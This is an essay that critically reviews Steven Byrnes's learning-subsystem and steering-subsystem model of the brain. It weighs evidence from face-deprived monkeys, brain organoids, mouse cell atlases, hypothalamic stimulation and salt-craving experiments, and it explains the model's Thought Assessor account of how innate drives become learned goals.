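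The findings in blind participants can be reconciled with those in face-deprived monkeys, because the blind participants had a lifetime in which to touch faces, at least their own, and Arbel's had also had training. But their responses also appear in the usual place, which needs explaining. Arcaro and colleagues attribute the location in sighted monkeys to where the monkeys look. A newborn macaque's visual cortex already has a map of the retina, and monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map for central vision. That can't explain the location in someone who has never seen anything. The long-range connections of the future face region might, and O'Doherty and colleagues cite evidence that such connections exist from early infancy. Innate connections would count as structure, which the model allows.

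Face-selective responses can even arise without exposure to faces or an innate template. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the training set of an image-recognition network. The trained network could still categorise faces and tell them apart. Using features learned from other objects, it had also developed a face-selective module, though a less specialised one than usual. This shows that selectivity without experience of faces does not prove innate knowledge of them. However, a brain needn't work the same way, and Arcaro's monkeys did lose their face patches.

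### Activity before any experience

A brain organoid is a small ball of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It has no eyes, ears or body, so its neurons' activity can't come from the senses. For the 2025 paper *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded from slices of eight human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites. The neurons fired together in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28% of the neurons took part in every burst, and these neurons fired in much the same order each time.

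The researchers found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of newborn mouse cortex. They found none in flat cultures of mouse neurons, which had been through the same early development but had lost their original arrangement. They conclude that the sequences come from an architecture that forms as the brain develops, not from experience.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), describes the firing sequences as instructions "for understanding the world", but the experiment doesn't support that description. A repeated order of firing isn't about anything in the world unless it corresponds to something there, and an organoid has no behaviour for the sequences to improve. The sequences are good evidence that patterned activity occurs before experience, but they provide no evidence that its output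 is useful.

An earlier finding that van der Molen and colleagues cite comes closer to challenging Byrnes's view. In the third week after birth, a mouse's hippocampus produces sequences that resemble those it will later produce as the mouse runs along a track, and more experience during that week doesn't improve them. Byrnes uses the hippocampus as his model of a structure that starts out empty. Yet the sequences could provide an order for storing later experiences without containing any information about the world. They would contradict him if they helped a mouse find its way before it had learned anything about its surroundings.

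### One algorithm and random wiring

Byrnes also makes two theoretical arguments. The first starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Different areas of an adult's cortex handle vision, movement, language and planning. If they all use the same algorithm, their different jobs must come from something else, which could be learning from different inputs and training signals. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex would make sense otherwise.

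Researchers disagree about how uniform the cortex is. The number of layers varies from three to six or more, and regions differ in their cells and connections. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if they ran unrelated programs. But even complete uniformity wouldn't show that the cortex starts without useful content, because genes could in principle set up one algorithm with different starting content in different areas. Engineers can do something similar with artificial networks, loading one design with different trained connection strengths so that one copy recognises speech and another recognises faces.

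His other argument is that random wiring would prevent this. Suppose a program has to predict a new restaurant's sales from local unemployment, grocery prices and so on. It could first mix these figures at random in thousands of ways, then learn which mixtures predict sales. Neuroscientists call this mixing pattern separation, and think that small neurons called granule cells do it in several parts of the brain. If the inputs to each granule cell are random, genes can't specify what the next neurons should do with that cell's signal, so those neurons have to learn it.

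The argument is strongest for the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Even one bit per cell would take more than six gigabytes, so the genome can't specify each connection individually. Genes could still create a regular pattern with a short rule, as a few lines of code can draw a large grid, so the genome's small size doesn't prove that the wiring is random. Byrnes also cites genetically identical fruit flies whose equivalent cells have different connections, but says he isn't sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.

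A reader of Byrnes's post objected that the argument fails for the cortex. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex's input layer respond to similar things, so it makes little difference which of them a later neuron connects to. The connections from that layer also don't look random. And when researchers keep a young animal's eyes shut, its visual cortex still develops neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this happens without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves severely disrupts the visual cortex. So these neurons may have learned about edges from activity that the retina generated on its own. The objection doesn't affect the argument about the cerebellum, but it greatly weakens the argument about the cortex, where most of the dispute is.

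### Pretraining by evolution

Retinal waves also bring Byrnes's view closer to that of people who compare evolution to pretraining. Both could say that evolution prepares visual cortex for edges. In Byrnes's view, evolution supplies practice data from which the cortex learns before birth, whereas in the pretraining view it builds useful connections into the cortex directly. The reader who raised the objection leaned toward built-in connections, arguing that there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes, so evolution would hardly make every animal learn about them again.

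Pretraining is plausible for content as simple and permanent as an edge. It is harder to defend for richer content, because a pretrained AI model stores its abilities in billions of separate numbers, and a genome is too small to hold such a list. Supporters of pretraining would need to show that a compact set of genetic instructions can produce the content they propose.

Byrnes expects opponents including Joshua Tenenbaum, whose school models thought as probabilistic programs, and Steven Pinker, who believes in evolved modules and addresses the issue in the fifth chapter of *The Blank Slate*. The face-deprived monkeys are evidence against an innate face module in the cortex, but they don't rule out modules for other things or modules in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists are right to study evolved behaviour and wrong about where in the brain it comes from.

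The neuroscientist Tony Zador is a less direct opponent. Byrnes objects that Zador's 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning* discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in this respect. If they do, animals that are competent from birth aren't evidence against a cortex that learns from scratch, because the brainstem could be responsible for their competence.

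Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having spent years assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, trying to explain facts about psychology and the brain on that basis, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. This is a fair reason for him to continue, but a weaker one for anyone else, since he is judging his own explanations. The experiments clearly show that learning shapes much of the cortex, and none of those discussed here shows the cortex producing something useful that the animal had no chance to learn. Whether the cortex starts with simple sensory content remains open.

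### What would refute the claim

Liu and colleagues suggest looking for links between cortical activity and where infants look before six months of age. That would help settle their dispute with Blumberg and Adolph, but a four-month-old's cortex could be guiding the eyes using what it has already learned. To refute Byrnes, researchers would need to find a useful behaviour that appears, at birth or later, without any relevant experience, including experience in the womb and practice signals such as retinal waves. They would also need to show that the cortex supplies the content. Silencing the relevant part of the cortex should abolish the behaviour, and neurons there should carry the specific information, such as the presence of a face, before the animal acts on it. One small example might not be enough, because Byrnes already expects a few minor exceptions.

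Many such discoveries would do little to explain what people care about. Innate neurons for detecting edges, or even for telling living things from non-living ones, would give the world model a head start but wouldn't make anything attractive or frightening. These neurons would matter more if genes could connect them to an innate drive.

The face experiments reveal a gap in Byrnes's argument that genes can't make such a connection to a learned category. Face patches appear in much the same places in everyone, even if their content is learned, so genes could specify a connection to the place where faces are usually represented. In a monkey that had never seen a face, the connection would lead to something else, but it could still evolve if it worked in animals with a normal upbringing. This method would be much less useful for concepts like debt or justice, unless they also turn out to have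 a standard location.

The findings that would matter most for caring are about how babies judge other people. In one well-known experiment, infants of six and ten months watched one shape with eyes help another up a hill and a third push it back. The infants then reached more often for the helper. Researchers later reported that three-month-olds show a similar preference in where they look, and some describe it as part of an innate moral core. Blumberg and Adolph reply that at three months the preference must either come from below the cortex or reflect something simpler about how the display looks. An innate preference for helpers would fit Byrnes's view well if it were in the brainstem. If it were in the cortex, part of what people care about would be innate there, which would conflict with his view that the cortex learns everything it knows.

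## Evidence that innate drives arise in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes's model says that the cortex starts out without useful content and that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply what it lacks. If so, these small structures must contain a great deal of inherited circuitry, and activity in them must be able to make an animal want something. Researchers have studied the first point by counting types of neuron, and the second mostly by switching neurons on and off.

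### Cell types in the mouse brain

In December 2023, several teams published atlases of the cells in the whole mouse brain. To build one, researchers measure which genes are active in millions of single cells, and a computer groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, which serve as provisional cell types. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The excitatory neurons of the cerebral cortex, including the hippocampus, formed 517 clusters. The corresponding group in the midbrain and hindbrain, which also includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin, formed 1,431, even though the cortex is at least four times as large as any other major part of the mouse brain.

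Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) got much the same result in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, using cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They found 4,998 clusters, with the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

These counts depend on how finely the computer divides the cells. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types, and they found that clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble one another more closely than cortical clusters do. The method could therefore have divided cells in those regions more finely than cells in the cortex. But the difference remains when the cells are sorted more coarsely, with the same cortical neurons forming 38 groups and their counterparts in the midbrain and hindbrain forming 84. The atlas may also understate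 the variety in the brainstem, because large neurons there often die while researchers are separating the cells.

The number of neuron types matters because genes can target a neuron only through the molecules it makes. They can connect a detector for expanding shapes to an escape circuit only if the cells at both ends are chemically distinctive. A region full of inherited wiring should therefore contain many types of neuron, while a region where learning decides most of the connections can have just a few types in very many copies.

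### Copying and diversifying

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, turn this contrast into a claim about how the two subsystems grow. Both of them had worked on Langlieb's atlas. They argue that learning regions grow by copying a standard unit, such as a small column of cortex, while steering regions grow by adding new types of neuron for new jobs. They express this as two power laws. A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent, in this case

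T = c · Nᵏ,

where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of types among them and c is a constant. If k were 0.3, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about twice as many types. If k were 1.2, it would have about sixteen times as many. (I.e. 10^0.3 ≈ 2 and 10^1.2 ≈ 16; both exponents are invented for illustration.) Chen and Macosko put k below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions.

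Their argument doesn't require an exponent above 1, because the contrast between copying cell types and diversifying them would hold even if the steering exponent, k, were exactly 1. Suppose two clumps of neurons in the brainstem have 10,000 cells and ten types each, with no type in common. Together they have twice the cells and twice the types of one clump, so k is 1. Two patches of cortex that share the same ten types have twice the cells of one patch but no extra types, so k is 0. For k to exceed 1, large steering regions would have to be more finely divided than small ones, which has a limit because a region can't have more types than neurons.

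The word "scaling" also suggests growth over evolutionary time, but an atlas compares regions within one species. Chen and Macosko do offer some evolutionary evidence. The human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly by producing more of the same cells, while the midbrain has continued to evolve new types. Yao and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite history. They think the lower parts of the brain handle survival and have kept much the same cell types, while those in the cortex and other upper parts have diversified faster. Comparable atlases of several species could settle this. Both teams agree that the lower regions contain many dedicated circuits, which matters more to Byrnes.

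Chen and Macosko do not provide independent support for Byrnes's model, though. They thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who had already cited the 2023 atlas in *Asterisk* as support for Byrnes. The cell counts do not depend on his model, and Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute found the same pattern without using his division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems.

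The excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring structure form only 148 clusters, yet Byrnes no longer counts the thalamus as part of the Learning Subsystem. A low variety of cell types is therefore an unreliable sign of learning. High variety is a sign of inherited circuitry, but not necessarily of drives. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, in which a circuit in the lower brainstem activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the airway, without the animal needing to want anything. Nobody knows how many of the thousands of types serve reflexes like this one and how many help to compute rewards.

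### Rage without a cortex

Some of the oldest evidence about drives comes from experiments on cats in the 1920s. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes how Bard cut through cats' brains to separate the forebrain from everything behind it. The cats hissed and struck out with their paws at nothing in particular if the hypothalamus stayed connected to the brainstem, but not if he cut behind the hypothalamus. So the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce an organised display of rage without the cortex. Researchers called this "sham rage", and the display doesn't prove that the cats were angry or wanted to hurt anything.

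Masserman thought that displays of this sort had little to do with emotion. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of electrical brain stimulation, he passed current into the hypothalamus of cats while they drank milk or licked their fur. The cats showed signs of emotion but carried on with what they were doing, and the signs vanished as soon as the current stopped. Masserman compared these signs to a muscle twitch. He also removed the hypothalamus from some cats and still saw emotional behaviour.

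That last result seems to contradict Bard's, but Bard's second cut also disconnected the forebrain, whereas Masserman's cats could presumably still use theirs. Perhaps a cat can still respond emotionally after losing either the forebrain or the hypothalamus, but not after losing both. Byrnes could also point out that the brainstem belongs to the Steering Subsystem, and that a cat might keep responding emotionally to things it had learned about while its hypothalamus was intact. Destroying a structure in an adult animal is therefore a poor test of where its motives originally came from.

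Electric current is also a crude tool, because it excites every cell near the electrode and any passing fibres. Researchers now often use optogenetics, in which they genetically alter chosen neurons so that light from an optical fibre switches them on or off. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews such work on a small area in the lower, outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Silencing this area in male mice abolishes their attacks on other males, and activating it makes them attack females and even inanimate objects. The same area also regulates actions by which mice seek out a fight, according to the review *Aggression Unleashed*, so it does more than produce biting. Cells nearer the front of the hypothalamus help to control mating and the care of young.

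### Telling a motive from a trigger

Starting a behaviour by stimulating a site shows only that the site can start it. The site might be a late link in a chain that begins elsewhere, like the nerve that makes a leg kick. But if stimulation creates a motive, the animal should use whatever it has learned about getting what it now wants, even if that means pressing a lever. It may also work to start or stop the stimulation, which would show that the activity feels good or bad to it, or at least acts as a reward or punishment.

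Activating a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus can make mice use a learned skill to get food. These hunger neurons are in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and become active when the body is short of energy. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate them for an hour in well-fed mice with no food present, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food. When stimulated mice that had been trained to press a lever had to press it more and more times for each pellet, they pressed it 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that delivered nothing.

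Every mouse ate more on its first trial, so the stimulation affected eating without practice. Stimulating hunger neurons changes what a mouse goes after within an hour. Chen and Macosko liken the Steering Subsystem to AlphaZero's scoring rule, but a change to that rule would take many games to affect most of the program's moves.

To study the desire for company, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, housed female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with a former cagemate. Mice that had been alone longer spent more time in contact, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. In the preoptic nucleus, in the front part of the hypothalamus, the researchers found neurons that were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when it had company. Stimulating these neurons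 made group-housed mice seek contact. Silencing them weakened the usual increase in contact after isolation.

The mice also avoided a chamber where the light switched these neurons on. So the activity that makes a mouse seek company is unpleasant, and company ends it. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes Stanford research that found much the same for thirst. The article presents this as support for drive reduction, the old theory that animals act to end an unpleasant state of need.

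This avoidance is some of the best evidence for Byrnes's view of reward. Evolution could not have prepared a mouse to fear a laboratory chamber, so the mouse has to learn where the unpleasant experience happens, and a signal from the hypothalamus changes how it values the place. Liu, Rahman and colleagues also found that mice depend on touch to tell whether they have company. Genes could connect touch to a drive without a learned concept of a cagemate. Chen and Macosko also count compassion and curiosity among the Steering Subsystem's innate drives, but an experiment on isolated mice is not evidence for those.

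Animals also seek out the activation of some neurons. The zona incerta, a thin region beside the main part of the hypothalamus, contains dopamine neurons that make mice groom themselves. In *Dopaminergic Neurons in Zona Incerta Drives Appetitive Self‐Grooming*, hungry mice could stay on the side of a box with food or on the side where light activated these neurons. They spent more time on the side with the light, and ate less as a result.

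Without a test like this, it is easy to misread behaviour. *Identification of a neurocircuit underlying regulation of feeding by stress-related emotional responses* reports that mice which had fasted for 12 hours stopped eating when researchers used light to stimulate a pathway from the hypothalamus to the septum, a structure in the forebrain. The mice avoided the whole side of the box where the light came on, which was also where the food was, apparently because the stimulation made it too unpleasant to eat there. An observer who saw only the uneaten food might instead conclude that the pathway signals fullness.

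### Where the motive is afterwards

Activating neurons with light can make an animal work for food or flee from the light, but the motive doesn't necessarily stay in those neurons. Hunger neurons normally fall silent within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite, yet the mouse still eats. To explain this, Chen, Lin and colleagues stimulated the neurons and found that one minute was enough to increase later eating. The effect grew until stimulation lasted about 30 minutes, and it weakened only modestly when the mice had to wait half an hour for food. They conclude that the hunger neurons feed into another circuit, where a hunger signal builds up. Stimulating the neurons' fibres in any one of three target areas was enough to produce the effect. Two are in the hypothalamus, but the third, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, is in the forebrain.

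Thirst does not work this way. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons while water was available, mice licked the spout about 500 times, compared with three times for controls. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank. Since the results differ even for needs as similar as food and water, neither may generalise to drives that nobody has tested.

Byrnes's model requires the signal that makes food good to originate in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but the cortex and striatum could then carry on the pursuit. Researchers could test this division by stimulating hunger neurons while silencing the possible downstream areas one at a time. If silencing part of the cortex or striatum stopped a mouse from pressing a lever for food but not from eating food in front of it, the Learning Subsystem would be supplying the means of getting food and the Steering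 Subsystem the urge to eat. If the urge disappeared too, the Steering Subsystem would look more like a switch for a motive that depends on the Learning Subsystem. Researchers would still need to find out whether that dependence was innate or learned.

### Emotions that people report

A few patients have described what hypothalamic stimulation feels like. In *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) studied one patient who had electrodes in 170 brain regions. Current near the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation makes animals attack, produced profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The effect varied with the dose, and the researchers compared it with sham trials.

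Shame is a surprising result of stimulating the hypothalamus, because it usually involves some idea of how one looks to other people. Perhaps the hypothalamus contains an innate core of shame that learned thoughts normally trigger. Alternatively, the current might have produced a general bad feeling that the patient's cortex turned into shame. The recordings don't show which explanation is right, because pulses to the hypothalamus also evoked responses in the amygdala, the insula and several parts of the frontal lobe. Parvizi and colleagues had only one patient, and they conclude that the hypothalamus and its connected structures together are causally important for emotion.

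Chen and Macosko list this case with several others, including one in which stimulating the hypothalamus caused déjà vu. The déjà vu case is a reason for caution about the whole list. Déjà vu concerns memory and is hardly a drive, and the stimulation also involved the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with the hypothalamus. An electrode in the Steering Subsystem may well be acting on the nearby Learning Subsystem.

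People can also show outward signs of an emotion without feeling it. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes seizures that begin in the hypothalamus and make people laugh or cry, though patients only occasionally report feeling amused or sad. Surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure near the hypothalamus, have triggered laughter with mirth in some patients and crying without sadness in others. A cat showing sham rage may or may not feel angry.

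Stimulation in the Learning Subsystem can produce emotions too. *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports that stimulating the amygdala evoked emotions 25 times in eight patients. Most were unpleasant, such as fear, anger and grief, but one patient felt happy. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes patients who laughed when researchers stimulated the front of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. Half of them also felt pleasure. Much of the rest of the cortex seems less responsive. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* notes that fear, the most common emotion in such studies, is evoked mostly by stimulating the amygdala and hippocampus and seldom by stimulating the outer side of the cortex.

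These results would place some drives in the Learning Subsystem if an emotion always originated at the site where stimulation evokes it. Byrnes can reply that the stimulation triggers learned predictions, which then act on the hypothalamus and brainstem. But a critic can equally argue that hypothalamic stimulation produces shame only through the cortex. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to stimulate one structure while silencing the other. This is possible in mice, which can't report whether they feel shame, but hardly possible in people.

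## How an innate drive becomes a wish about the world

Stimulating hunger neurons can make a mouse press a lever, but the mouse had to learn about levers, and its genes could not have specified in advance which neurons would represent them. People's wishes, such as getting out of debt or eating a particular kind of Swedish cake, are even further from anything innate. Byrnes thinks a loop between the two subsystems turns innate drives into explicit goals, which are wishes about the world framed in learned concepts. He presents the loop as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

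### One pass around the loop

The loop begins with a thought, Byrnes's word for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment. It may be a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up. The senses and the world model rule out some thoughts but leave many possible. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't make themselves believe they are doing it.

The Thought Assessors then respond to the thought. Each is a learned circuit that predicts one Steering Subsystem signal. One predicts salivation, another goosebumps and another crying. The most important one predicts valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the present thought or situation is good or bad. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mostly in and around the striatum. He calls their combined output a scorecard, and it covers the same signals for every thought.

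The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses and from the body, such as pain or a shortage of energy. Its innate circuits then release hormones, trigger reflexes and set the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger, lasts longer and can start to move the muscles. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. A person might think of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keep whichever thought has the higher valence. Byrnes argues that the two thoughts have to take turns because each involves much of the cortex. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze also consider one path and then the other.

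The Thought Assessors then move their predictions closer to the signals the Steering Subsystem actually produced, and the cortex becomes more likely to generate thoughts with positive valence. The cortex also learns by predicting what the senses will detect next. Actual sensory input corrects those predictions, which allows much of the world model to form without reward, although reward affects what a person chooses to look at or study.

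The cortex corresponds to both the world model and the move selection in the chess program AlphaZero, and the Assessor for valence corresponds to its value function. AlphaZero has nothing like the other Assessors.

### Why a fixed list of predictions helps

Genes can't specify which neurons will represent debt, but they can specify the other wiring that a dread of debt needs. They can connect a patch of striatum, in both directions, with the circuit that releases stress hormones, and give the patch input from a large area of cortex. The patch then learns to predict the circuit's activity. As Marblestone explains in Asterisk, an Assessor may start with input from many cortical neurons, then keep the connections that improve its predictions while the rest weaken.

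Byrnes illustrates this with the thought of kittens shivering in cold rain. Certain neurons in his cortex represent that scene and help him predict what would happen to them. The Assessor for crying has learned that activity in these neurons often comes before tears. The same neurons therefore store knowledge and trigger crying, even when he only imagines the scene. Debt could come to matter to someone who has lain awake worrying about a bill in the same way. The Steering Subsystem would receive a prediction of stress and could respond to it without representing debt.

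This solution loses information. If debt and an approaching exam produce the same scorecard, no innate rule can treat them differently. But the cortex still represents the difference and can make a different plan for each.

Marblestone sees a possible precedent for the Assessors in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This shows that even a tiny brain can use many separate training signals, but not that a mammal has hundreds of them or that they do what Byrnes proposes.

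### Learning to want cake

Byrnes illustrates the loop with his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake covered in marzipan, which he first ate two years earlier. Before his first bite, he would have said the cake would be good, because his world model predicted it. But his Thought Assessors had not yet been trained on this cake and predicted only a mild reaction. When he took a bite, taste signals reached his brainstem, and innate circuits there produced a much stronger reaction. The Steering Subsystem then sent corrections to the Assessors.

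A simple formula shows what such corrections do. Let V be the valence that the Assessor predicts for the thought of eating the cake, and r the valence that the Steering Subsystem issues once the cake is in the mouth. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that each bite corrects:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Suppose, for illustration, that V starts at 0, r is 1 and α is 0.5. The first bite raises V to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, the second to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875. Each bite halves the remaining error, so the changes get smaller as the taste becomes less surprising. At this rate, a single slice is enough to create a strong preference.

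The bites change V but not the innate response to the taste. Because V is the prediction for a thought, it can be high when there is no cake in the room. An innate response to certain tastes has now given a learned concept a positive valence, which is the beginning of an explicit goal.

### From wanting cake to getting it

A positive valence for the thought of cake doesn't yet explain why anyone would phone a bakery, since sitting and thinking about cake all day might seem just as good. Byrnes answers that thoughts about eating cake vary in how real they are, from idle musing, through a possible plan and a firm decision, to the sight of a forkful on its way to the mouth.

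The same formula can pass value back along this series if the prediction for a later thought replaces r. Suppose a decision to buy the cake starts with a value of 0 and leads to the thought of the approaching fork, which has a value of 0.875. The decision's value then rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.875 − 0) = 0.4375. Engineers call this temporal-difference learning, and many reinforcement learning programs use it.

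With enough repetition, a decision that always led to cake would become almost as attractive as the fork. Idle musing would stay less attractive because it often leads nowhere. If it led to a decision only half the time, its value would settle at about half the decision's. Each step from musing toward a workable plan therefore raises valence and each step back lowers it, so the person tends to move forward and buy the cake. Byrnes thinks people learn this general pattern very early in life. They can then apply it to a new wish immediately, without having to practise buying each new kind of cake.

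One reader objected that vividly imagining a cake should activate the concept of eating it much more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map does, even though looking up the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell plans from fantasies, so the cortex must contain signals that distinguish them, and that the Assessors learn to use those signals. Fantasies stay mildly attractive because they sometimes turn into plans. This is plausible, but he doesn't say what the signals are and admits he has no rigorous model of this step. His account of how people plan to get cake is therefore much less complete than his account of how they come to like the thought of it.

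### Deferring and overriding

A person walking to the bakery isn't tasting cake yet, so the valence that keeps them walking must come from something other than tasting cake. Byrnes (2022), in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, proposes that the Steering Subsystem can set each of its signals in two ways. It can defer, adopting the Assessor's prediction as the actual signal, or it can override that prediction, in which case its innate circuits set the signal using other information.

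His example is going upstairs to fetch a sweater on a cold day. The idea of wearing the sweater has a positive predicted valence, and the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence against that prediction, so it defers to it for the thirty seconds the walk takes. Once the sweater is on, signals of warmth and softness reach the brainstem, which overrides the prediction with a positive valence of its own.

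Deferring doesn't train the Assessor as long as the thought stays the same, because r then equals V in the formula, so the error is zero and V doesn't change. New information about what is good comes from the overrides. Byrnes thinks the idea of getting the sweater stays in mind throughout the walk, so learning can connect the warmth directly to that idea without working back through every stair.

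Byrnes finds another possible example in a story by the psychotherapist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and his drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about a quarter of an hour of terror, the fear suddenly vanished and didn't return. Byrnes suggests that the fear had sustained itself because the Assessors kept predicting it and the Steering Subsystem kept deferring to them. Eventually an innate circuit overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and this corrected the predictions. He calls this explanation "speculation piled on top of speculation". The fear might equally have faded within the learned circuits, with no override.

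Byrnes doubts that the brain switches cleanly between deferring to learned predictions and overriding them, and thinks it may often take a weighted average. The brain can also defer to the prediction for valence while overriding the one for goosebumps. When it defers completely, all the information about whether a thought is good comes from learned circuits, which complicates any claim that people's caring is in the Steering Subsystem.

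Byrnes also defines value differently from standard reinforcement learning, where it means the expected sum of future rewards. His Assessor predicts roughly the next override, whenever it comes. The two definitions are equivalent in chess or Go, where the only score comes at the end of the game. They differ for a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds instead of 20. A sum would make the longer pain twice as bad, but Byrnes says he doesn't think of it that way and couldn't tell the two apart five minutes later.

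### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

The best evidence for overriding comes from an experiment with very salty water. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how the body's needs change the value of a reward, so that seawater, normally nasty, tastes good to an animal short of sodium. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a learned cue for salt would also change in value, even if the animal had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

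Researchers put tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed through the tubes. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats couldn't do anything to get or avoid the liquids. After at least 50 pairings, they reliably turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

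The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a craving for salt, which these rats had never had before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active. Most of the rats also made the mouth and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. Once the amount of salt in their bodies had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

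Learned valence can't explain this result by itself. If V for the salt lever had fallen to −1 during training, the formula would keep it there until the rat tasted salt in its new state and received a positive r. The rats should therefore have avoided the lever when they first saw it in that state.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a solution to this problem. They add a factor κ for the current state of the body, and κ equals 1 if that state is the same as during training. In many cases κ multiplies the learned reward, so hunger makes a food cue more attractive. But κ is always positive, so multiplying by it can't make a negative value positive. For the salt cue, they therefore add log κ to the learned value. If the learned value is −1.3 and the craving makes log κ equal to 2, the new value is −1.3 + 2 = 0.7,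 and the lever attracts the rat without any new learning.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain how the brain applies the craving for salt to the salt lever rather than the sugar lever. In the 2024 essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that the lever produces two separate predictions. The Assessor for valence predicts something bad, while another Assessor predicts the taste of salt. When the body is short of salt, an innate rule in the Steering Subsystem makes imminent salt good, so the Steering Subsystem overrides the bad prediction. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the rats must have used a memory of the salty taste, separate from the memory of how unpleasant it was.

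The experiment is stronger evidence for separate predictions than for where Byrnes locates the rule. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The combination of the lever and the craving raised it most in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and also raised it in the midbrain region containing dopamine neurons. They report no clear change in the hypothalamus. The hormones that signal salt deficiency act on the lower brainstem, as Byrnes would expect, but also on part of the amygdala. Fos shows where neurons were active but not which of them applied the rule, so the rule could still be in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where Byrnes puts it because his model requires it.

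He isn't certain about the rest of his explanation either. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary food must have tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they need it and generalised this to a much stronger taste. In that case, the reversal would have come from the Assessor for valence, and no override would have been necessary.

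### When rats have to taste first

In other experiments, rats don't adjust until they have tried a food in the new state, which psychologists call incentive learning. Byrnes describes a study by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty animal. Rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

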